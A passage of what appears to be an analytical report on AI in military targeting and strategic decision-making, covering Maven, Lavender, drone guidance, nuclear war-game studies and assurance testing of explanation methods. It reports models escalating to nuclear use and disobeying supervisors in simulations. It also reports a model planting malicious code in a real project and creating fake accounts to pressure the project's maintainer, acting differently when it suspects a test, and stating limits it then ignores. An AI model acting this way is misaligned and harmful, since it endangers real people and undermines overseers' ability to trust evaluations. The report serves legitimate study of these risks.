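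Estimates of the gain in speed are just as imprecise. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while War on the Rocks puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons use different baselines, and neither separates the software's effect from that of the number of aircraft and missiles available or the decades American planners had spent compiling targets in Iran.

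Maven uses deep learning. Its computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite pictures, and Claude is also a deep network. Accounts of Claude's job differ. Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on that gives people a sophisticated interface to Maven's other parts and doesn't directly recommend targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to produce lists of targets ranked by strategic importance.

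An AI system used as an interface can change a decision as much as one used as an adviser, for example if its summary leaves out the only report of a school. The evidence about Claude may also soon be out of date. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. On May 1, it expanded the list of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight.

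### The human checks

Defense One, drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, describes the usual American process. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. For sites chosen in advance, Albergotti adds, reviewers check again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images. RTÉ reported that Cooper has said people will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

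These accounts show that people approve targets, but not how long each person spends on a target or what share of targets people reject. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether people are checking the targets or just approving them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

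### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there has been no final count.

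The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 a wall separated it from the compound and it had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The American targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

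The error therefore began with an old record, and there is no public evidence that a neural network misclassified the school as a barracks. In the first accounts, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials also blamed a compressed schedule and cuts to the command's civilian-protection team, which had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible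 for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The two accounts are compatible, because one concerns how the error arose and the other why nobody caught it. According to the officials, over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, which is a weaker claim than that AI chose the school. They also spoke anonymously, about a report the public can't read.

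This differs a little from the automation bias in the experiments with aircraft silhouettes, where people accepted bad advice that was shown to them. Here staff seem to have assumed that the software had made a check it may never have made. They needed to see how old the building's label was, and that nobody had compared it with recent pictures. A heat map would not have helped them, because the label came from a database and the map could only have highlighted parts of the building.

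The size of the list also mattered. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and such errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one such record is about 10% in a list of 100 targets and 63% in a list of 1,000. If faster planning produces longer lists, it raises the expected number of wrong strikes even when each target gets the same scrutiny as before. Before this war, staff were already doing in several minutes much work that had once taken hours.

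### Would a better model have spotted the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A later experiment casts doubt on the claim about satellite images. The evaluation company Vals asked several AI models to mark military targets on public satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025 that showed the dividing wall. When told the images were real, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

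The experiment isn't evidence about what happened in February, and Vals didn't establish that any model it tested had a role in the strike. The scoring was also rather harsh, because any box that covered the school counted as marking it. A model that drew one box around the whole compound could presumably fail just as one that singled out the school would. The photographs also didn't test the suggestion about internet searches. But the result is a good reason not to assume that adding a language model to the process would have saved the children. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's frontier systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

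### An investigation without a published report

The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported. By September, officials said it had been all but complete for several months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth told staff they meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. There was no sign of a published report by early December. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand it over.

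The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The closest it has come is Cooper's testimony, reported by Bloomberg and repeated in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

On September 17, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike on the school, that the attack was indiscriminate and that it was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department rejected the findings.

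The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This doesn't quite fit the other details in the mission's account, because an outdated label on a building and a mistaken report about a person are different errors with different remedies. Both may have occurred, and the Pentagon's report could presumably settle the matter.

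Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the checks' reliability can't be judged without knowing how many anomalies they missed. If staff trusted Maven to catch stale data when it wasn't designed to, they may trust it even more now that it catches some.

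### The Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, Israel has used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Another system, Lavender, reportedly helped identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The case for the Gospel rests mostly on the number of targets produced. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) until 2023, said that the targeting division that uses it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, up from about 50 a year previously. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, identified a likely source of error: the system had data on what counted as a target but not on what didn't, because analysts had discarded the cases they rejected. A model trained without those cases has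 little chance to learn to recognize a building that isn't a target.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whose anonymous testimony +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point its list held as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, yet spent seconds on each name (20, by one officer's account), mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify their accounts.

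According to the officers, the 90% figure came from checking a sample of the names on Lavender's list and finding 90% of them correct. On that reading, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who didn't belong on it, which is consistent with the Lieber Institute's warning that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The figure can't mean that Lavender wrongly flagged 10% of all civilians, because Gaza has more than two million people and the list would then have held about 200,000 names.

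Even this number is rough. If the checkers had looked at 100 names and found 90 correct, the list could plausibly contain anywhere from about 1,800 to 6,500 mistakes. The estimate would also depend on whom the checkers counted as a member, since a police officer or a cousin who shares a fighter's phone might be hard to classify. The list isn't a record of strikes, so the error rate can't be converted into a number of deaths.

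Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors, because most people on such a list would be men. It would remove a woman whom the software had confused with a militant, but not a man wrongly flagged because of his name or a secondhand phone.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. In its reply to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer statement that June, the IDF (2024) acknowledged the Gospel by name and described its tools as a form of big data processing, which many armed forces use.

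The disagreement is partly about words, since a database that scores people can guide a strike without anyone calling it a list of targets. More importantly, it is about practice. The IDF described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did under pressure, and both descriptions could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also hold that such tools serve only a very preliminary stage of targeting. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would resolve much of the disagreement, but the IDF hasn't published them.

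The IDF has since told The Washington Post, in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that its tools reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate. To support this claim, it would have to compare strikes planned with and without the tools, under the same rules on acceptable civilian deaths. Those rules may have mattered more than Lavender's errors. According to the officers, the army often bombed low-ranking militants at home with their families, so a strike could kill everyone in the house even when Lavender had identified the man correctly.

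Neither the IDF's statements nor the officers' testimony confirms that Lavender or the Gospel uses deep learning. Commentators describe the Gospel as machine learning, a broader category, and Lavender's scores, which are based on shared characteristics, could come from a simple weighted sum. The two systems may therefore be poor evidence about deep learning, though they are good evidence about what can happen when a machine supplies targets faster than people can check them. Internal documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe another system, Server in the Sky, which detects and classifies targets on board Israeli Hermes drones. Modern software for that job usually relies on deep networks.

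### Drones that finish the flight themselves

Many small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot who watches their video. Jamming can cut that link, and so can hills and buildings as the drone descends. Guidance software for the last part of the flight is meant to solve this. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software then keeps the vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers towards it.

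Following a target that a person has already identified is a much easier task for software than recognising one. A tracker only has to find where a patch of one video frame has moved to in the next, which engineers can do with or without deep learning. Recognition software has to classify the shape under the trees as a tank without a person's help. When a drone with a tracker hits its target, the hit is evidence that the drone steers well, but not that its software can tell a tank from a tractor.

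Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. One, Aero Center, cited protecting civilians as a reason. These companies were describing their own products, and the arrangement protects people less than it seems to if the link fails after the operator's command, because the operator would not see a child who walked into view in the last three seconds.

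Distribution shift affects recognisers more than trackers. Both can lose a vehicle that drives behind a building or into smoke, and may switch to a similar one alongside. But a recogniser can also fail on a vehicle in plain view because the crew has added a metal cage or snow has fallen.

A hit rate means little unless its source explains what it counts. Suppose soldiers launch 100 drones with guidance software, 40 crash or lose their way, and 30 of the remaining 60 hit their targets. The hit rate is 30% of all drones launched, or 50% of those that reached the final approach. A manufacturer could accurately advertise the 50% rate and compare it with a competitor's rate for all drones launched. The comparison would be even more misleading if experienced crews flew the manufacturer's drones and beginners flew the competitor's.

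A figure from the Russian defence ministry needs the same supporting details as one from a Ukrainian start-up before anyone relies on it, because both organisations are promoting weapons and trying to win a war. Videos of successful strikes from either side don't provide those details, because viewers can't tell how many drones missed. In a fair comparison, the same crews would fly with the software switched on or off at random, on the same days and against the same jamming. Combat units could do this if they accepted missing some targets, though a crew that trusts the software might understandably refuse to switch it off.

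### What a combat record leaves out

Records like these are good evidence that armed forces can use a system in war and want more of it. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's claims about growth that it now has roughly 80,000. In an earlier exercise, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The Pentagon has since made Maven a permanent budget programme. It would probably not have kept and expanded software that constantly crashed or that officers found useless.

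Popularity is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because users may never learn about their mistakes. The world knows about Minab because the building was full of children. If the same database had mislabelled an empty warehouse, destroying it would probably have been recorded as a success. Damage assessment doesn't solve this, because it usually establishes whether a weapon hit the intended building, not whether the building should have been a target. Maven helps with both choosing targets and assessing damage, so a wrong label could carry over from targeting to damage assessment.

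Independent confirmation is rare for the same reason. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's computer vision had helped find targets. According to the monitoring group Airwars, the Iraqi government said the strikes hit civilian sites and members of its own security forces. Even if that is right, an outsider could not tell whether the software was at fault without knowing which sites it had flagged and which ones people had added. Similarly, the White House described all 13,000 targets in Iran as legitimate military targets, while reporters documented damage to civilian facilities.

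Nobody knows how many wrong targets the older, slower process without AI would have produced in Iran. That process also made deadly errors, such as the August 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Maven may well make fewer errors per target than its predecessors did, but it could still cause more deaths in total by making ten times as many strikes possible. Outsiders would need an error rate from the campaign itself to work out which effect is larger.

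### Did an explanation ever change a decision?

No public account of these wars documents an explanation of a network's output leading someone to call off, approve or redirect a strike. The officers who described Lavender spoke of scores and of checking that the target was a man, but not of weighing reasons given by the software. The reporting on Maven describes boxes, rankings and summaries. In Ukraine, a pilot with a few seconds of video left has no time to read an explanation.

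Such cases may exist in secret, and they would be especially hard to detect from outside because a strike that an analyst cancels leaves no crater for reporters to find. The closest public example is Maven's new set of checks, which flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. But those checks don't explain what a network did with that intelligence, and no one has said publicly whether any anomaly they caught stopped a strike.

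## Simulated crises and the evidence on strategic decisions

Advice on strategic decisions is hard to test because the few nuclear crises since 1945 involved different weapons, leaders and stakes, and none has an agreed right answer. Historians still argue about whether Kennedy took too much risk over Cuba in 1962, and the peaceful ending doesn't settle the argument because a reckless decision can turn out well. Testing is also hard because opponents react. The label software gives a tank doesn't change the tank, but a rival government that learns how its opponent makes decisions can change its own plans.

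Armed forces have long used models of war despite these problems. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated.

Researchers therefore use simulation in place of measurement. They write an imaginary crisis, have language models play the leaders, and count the actions the models take. Armed forces are trying similar games that include people. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the centre held its first AI-enabled war game in November 2025 to test whether people and AI could work as a team.

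### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), the best-known early experiment, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each game, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

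The researchers gave every action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for leaving things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. These weights are a judgment. One nuclear strike counts the same as five acts of non-violent escalation, so two games with equal scores could have ended very differently.

All five models escalated early in the games, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. When a model acts as an adviser, those rare cases matter more than its average behavior, because one of them could start a war.

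In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared how often language models and people chose each action in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The people were 214 national-security experts playing in teams, and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played simulated teams. The researchers found considerable agreement overall but large differences on particular actions, and wrote that the models could be more aggressive. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises the result more strongly, describing the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. In the 2024 study, telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious defect in software meant to predict how particular leaders will behave.

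All these models are now obsolete, so the results don't predict what current ones would do. Comparing models with experts is still the better design, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether aggressive choices come from the model or the scenario.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, State Alpha and State Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

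On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions came from an escalation ladder, a concept from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The game gave the models only descriptions of the actions, not their values, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons at 450.

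| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

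GPT-5.2's 14% needs a correction because both of its all-out wars began by accident. Accidents in the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. This makes GPT-5.2 look slightly better, although choosing an expanded nuclear campaign still shows little restraint.

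Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 the most. Its median peak on the ladder was 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins were among the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, this would happen about 3% of the time. That suggests deadlines mattered, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, such as regime survival or fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

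### From a game to real advice

The rules of this game favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, with some limits on strategic nuclear threats, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect who won. The game treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

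The simulation's rules partly explain the absence of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". A player who conceded while the other side pressed on would lose ground, and the models had access to the results of their earlier moves. A fairer test would include crises in which a concession sometimes ends the danger. In 1962, for example, the secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

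The game also gave its leaders personalities. It described Beta's leader as unpredictable and fond of risk, and warned Alpha about this. Payne labels Gemini "The Madman", partly because it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, but the game gave that reputation to every model that played Beta. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently with the same instructions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how far any of them would escalate under other rules.

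No people played the game either. According to one of the paper's subsection titles, the nuclear taboo is weaker than expected, but without human players there is no way to tell whether people would have been more cautious in the same game. They might not have been, since they would have known that nobody would die.

The sample is also small. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. Even if those appearances were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it does so would be about 19%, too high to be reassuring in a real crisis.

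The largest gap between these games and the expected use of language models is that the models in the games made the decisions instead of advising the people who do. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and expects them to influence crises through target selection, assessments of escalation and communication. An adviser's influence depends on whom it advises. A cautious president might ignore a hawkish recommendation, or might be swayed by a list of five options that leaves out the most peaceful one. To measure this, researchers would have officials play the same crisis with and without the model's advice, some of it deliberately bad.

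One finding does carry over fairly well. If a model's restraint can disappear when the scenario changes, its restraint in one kind of crisis is poor evidence of how it will behave in another. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rates or on how the game awarded territory. Testers can check for this by running the same crisis with and without a deadline and changing nothing else.

Researchers are also testing a wider range of decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and in which better reasoning didn't reduce the danger. It concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that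 lead to catastrophic escalation. That is a good reason to keep such a model away from any launch system, since this precaution works without verifying the model.

### When a model suspects a test

A prompt that tells a model to lead State Alpha against State Beta gives it strong evidence that the scenario is a game. Recent work on hacking shows how much this can complicate the results.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. During the test, the model tried to plant malicious code in an unrelated, real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*.

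The institute then put eight models through 100 simulated versions of such a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials, while three later Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models also raised the possibility much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect their limits. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of trials. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the change came from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

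Suspecting that a scenario is simulated can make a model look too dangerous as well as too safe, because it may behave worse towards targets it thinks are imaginary than towards real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of trials that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It is not known what it would have done if it had believed the results were real.

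Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has labelled the situation a simulation. They point out that in the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. By the same reasoning, a nuclear launch in a war game is a warning worth investigating, but a peaceful record offers only weak reassurance if the model had identified the game as a likely test of its peacefulness.

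They also found that asking a model about its intentions can be misleading. They resumed Mythos 5's task from a summary of its earlier work, after adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, the model generally said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

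This evidence comes only from cybersecurity, and the institute doesn't claim that it applies to other fields. But a defence ministry might well test a planning model by asking it when nuclear use would be justified. Sensible answers would be weak evidence of what the same model would recommend late in a long crisis, after its earlier plans had failed.

### Explaining a chess program

A strategic adviser also has to give reasons that its users can check. A NATO paper addressed this by applying LIME to a deep-learning chess program, with chess as a stand-in for strategic warfare. Chess is convenient because a program can analyse millions of positions, and anyone who doubts its advice can play on and see what happens.

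Chess programs usually estimate how far ahead one side is with a single number. To explain that number, software can take pieces off the board, much as LIME blanks out patches of a photograph, and estimate how much each piece contributes. A player might learn that the program scores one knight far above the usual three pawns, perhaps because it shields the king, which shows the player what to protect. The military equivalent would be learning that the software's confidence in a plan depends mostly on holding one bridge.

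However, players more often want to know why the program recommends a particular move, and the reason may lie several moves ahead. If the program gives up the knight to force checkmate four moves later, a list of the expected moves and replies would show the plan, but the current value of each piece wouldn't. The player could test the list by looking for a better reply. Removing pieces also creates positions that no sensible game would reach, so the program's scores for them may be unreliable, much as a network may fail on a photograph with the turret painted over.

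Chess is also easier to explain than war because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and everybody agrees on who won. A general who received the program's expected sequence of moves would still have to judge whether the enemy had the forces and goals the program assumed.

### Three questions about a decision-support system

Probasco and colleagues offer commanders a simpler way to judge such software. Commanders ask how well defined the system's scope is (what people should and shouldn't use it for), whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well the operator and the machine work together, including how the operator understands the output.

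They use forecasting to illustrate the questions. Suppose a defence ministry is considering software that predicts violent uprisings from news and social media. The American contractor Leidos has advertised forecasts of instability up to five years ahead.

The scope of this software should already worry the ministry. Weather follows well-understood physical laws and instruments measure it constantly, yet forecasts are reliable only for about a week. Political behaviour is more complex and harder to observe. Software built to measure public mood in one dialect of Arabic may also fail in a country where people speak another.

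Most of the available data are the wrong kind. The software may have billions of posts to learn from, but Probasco and colleagues estimate that there have been at most hundreds of past uprisings. People who post online may not represent the population, and what they write may not match what they do.

A message that there is "a 90% chance of an uprising" can make an operator too confident. Probasco and colleagues prefer to say that in 90% of past cases with these indicators, unrest followed within a stated number of weeks. This is better, but the message should also give the number of cases. If 90% means nine cases out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The operator should also know how many uprisings began without the indicators.

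Probasco and colleagues consider this use of AI suspect. By their reasoning, the ministry might still use the software to help analysts identify countries that deserve a closer look, but not to decide where to send troops. Even a correct forecast can mislead someone who hears what they want to hear. In the ancient story behind the paper's title, an oracle tells King Croesus that he will destroy a great empire if he attacks Persia, so he attacks and destroys his own.

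For systems that pass these questions, Probasco and colleagues recommend qualified operators, repeated certification of the whole unit, records of every failure, and rules for when to stop using the systems. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a policy version of the same advice, also recommends giving military units a responsible-AI officer.

The framework is practical, but it sets no pass marks, so two commanders could ask the same questions and reach opposite conclusions. It also suits a targeting team, which can practise with its software every day and learn from mistakes, better than a head of government, who may face only one nuclear crisis in a lifetime. Interest in wider uses is nevertheless growing, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes AI's role in other military decisions as untapped.

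### Who decides, and who informs

Governments' firmest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use these weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment alongside the United States that year. In the defence act for 2025, Congress then included a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

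The November 2024 statement on human control by Presidents Biden and Xi was a notable agreement between rivals, but it didn't define control or provide a way to check compliance. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it.

The American law concerns carrying out a decision, and the statement with China concerns the decision itself. Only the 2022 commitments mention informing the decision, which is where AI advice would come in. A later administration can replace a posture review, however. And under the 2022 wording, an officer who forwards a machine's summary to the president is a human in the loop, even if the officer could not have noticed that the summary was wrong.

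IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that such systems shape the choices before a person begins to consider them. A president could have complete control over the final order and still choose from three options that software selected, based on a threat assessment that software wrote. None of the promises sets a standard for that software's accuracy or for its explanations.

Warning data can also be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles launched by the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm because he could compare it with other evidence. He doubted the alarm partly because the system showed only five missiles and ground radar showed none.

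Petrov's scepticism was also reasonable because false alarms are likely to be far more common than real attacks. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years. Even if the system detects every attack, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one. AI might reduce the false alarms by combining satellite and radar data. But if it shows only a combined score, the operator can't compare the separate readings as Petrov did. A promise that a human will decide doesn't guarantee that the human will see those readings.

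## The evidence explanation methods would need before lethal or strategic use

Engineers often justify safety-critical systems with an assurance case. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adopts a standard definition of this as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The argument is a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and test results at the bottom. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also adds "defeaters" to the tree, which are doubts that leave the argument incomplete. If an army writes down in advance which results would defeat a claim, it will find a bad result harder to explain away.

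*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a reusable argument for justifying explanations. It requires developers to show that the method faithfully explains the right thing, that the explanation reaches the right people when and where they need it, and that those people can understand its format.

Suppose an army wants to claim that trained operators reject more of its tank detector's wrong target nominations when they see the detector's heat map, and don't reject more of the right ones. The claim covers one version of the detector, used on daylight drone video over farmland, with ten seconds for each nomination.

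Proving this would not make the detector fit for use. In the earlier example, a drone's network wrongly flagged 495 harmless objects. If operators accepted 20% of these detections without the map and 10% with it, the map would reduce the number of harmless objects they approved from 99 to about 50, which may still be far too many. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves.

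### Faithfulness on the fielded model

The army first has to test whether the map describes the network it will use. Engineers often compress a trained network to fit a drone's processor, which can change how the network behaves. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants explanations to help developers find bias in the trained model, the version that runs in service, or both.

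The deletion, randomisation and planted-shortcut tests described earlier suit this claim. Testers should run the deletion test mainly on wrong nominations, because the claim depends on those. If the network gets two labels in every 100 wrong, the maps could be faithful for the other 98 and still be misleading about every error.

The claim that a heat map shows what a network relied on fails if the map barely changes when testers randomize the network's weights, or if covering the highlighted areas affects its output no more than covering other areas. In the second case, testers should first rule out interchangeable clues, because a network that can switch to another clue may give the same output even when the one it used is covered.

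Faithfulness matters even if operators make better decisions with an unfaithful map, because that benefit depends on the map happening to highlight what the operator needs to see. This may no longer hold when the season changes or the network is updated. A faithful map is more likely to expose a new fault.

### When conditions change

A good explanation map stays much the same when nothing relevant has changed, but changes when the network starts relying on something else. Ward and Habli warn that small changes to the input can greatly alter the explanations post-hoc methods produce.

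*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* recommends metamorphic testing, which checks relations that should hold between the outputs for related inputs. If testers move the photograph ten pixels to the left, the map should shift by the same amount. If they brighten the photograph slightly and the score stays the same, the map's highlight shouldn't move from the turret to the trees.

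Passing these tests isn't enough, because a map that always highlights the middle of the vehicle would also look stable, so testers need to repeat the faithfulness tests in snow, from steep angles and with other sensors. For example, the network might respond to dark ground where a warm engine has melted the snow, while the map still highlights the turret. The map would then reassure an operator even though the label had little to do with the turret.

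That result would disprove the claim for winter but not necessarily for summer. The army could still make the claim for summer if its software recognised snow and withheld the map. EASA wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the range and distribution for which developers guarantee performance. This monitor also needs testing, because if it recognises only 60% of winter pictures, operators will see an unproven map with the other 40%.

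### How many operators the trial needs

The main experiment should randomly assign trained operators to three groups. One group sees each nomination with the picture and the network's confidence, and another also sees the heat map. The third sees a plain box around the suspected vehicle instead of the heat map, to test whether the map does more than show people where to look.

Let p₁ be the share of wrong nominations that operators accept without the map, and p₂ the share they accept with it. If the judgments are independent, the number of wrong nominations each group must judge is

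n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a map with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is why small improvements require large trials.

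For a fall from 20% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 196 wrong nominations per group.

But judgments by the same person aren't independent, because a careless operator will accept many wrong nominations and a suspicious one few. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction for students taught in groups, and it applies equally to judgments grouped by operator:

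design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

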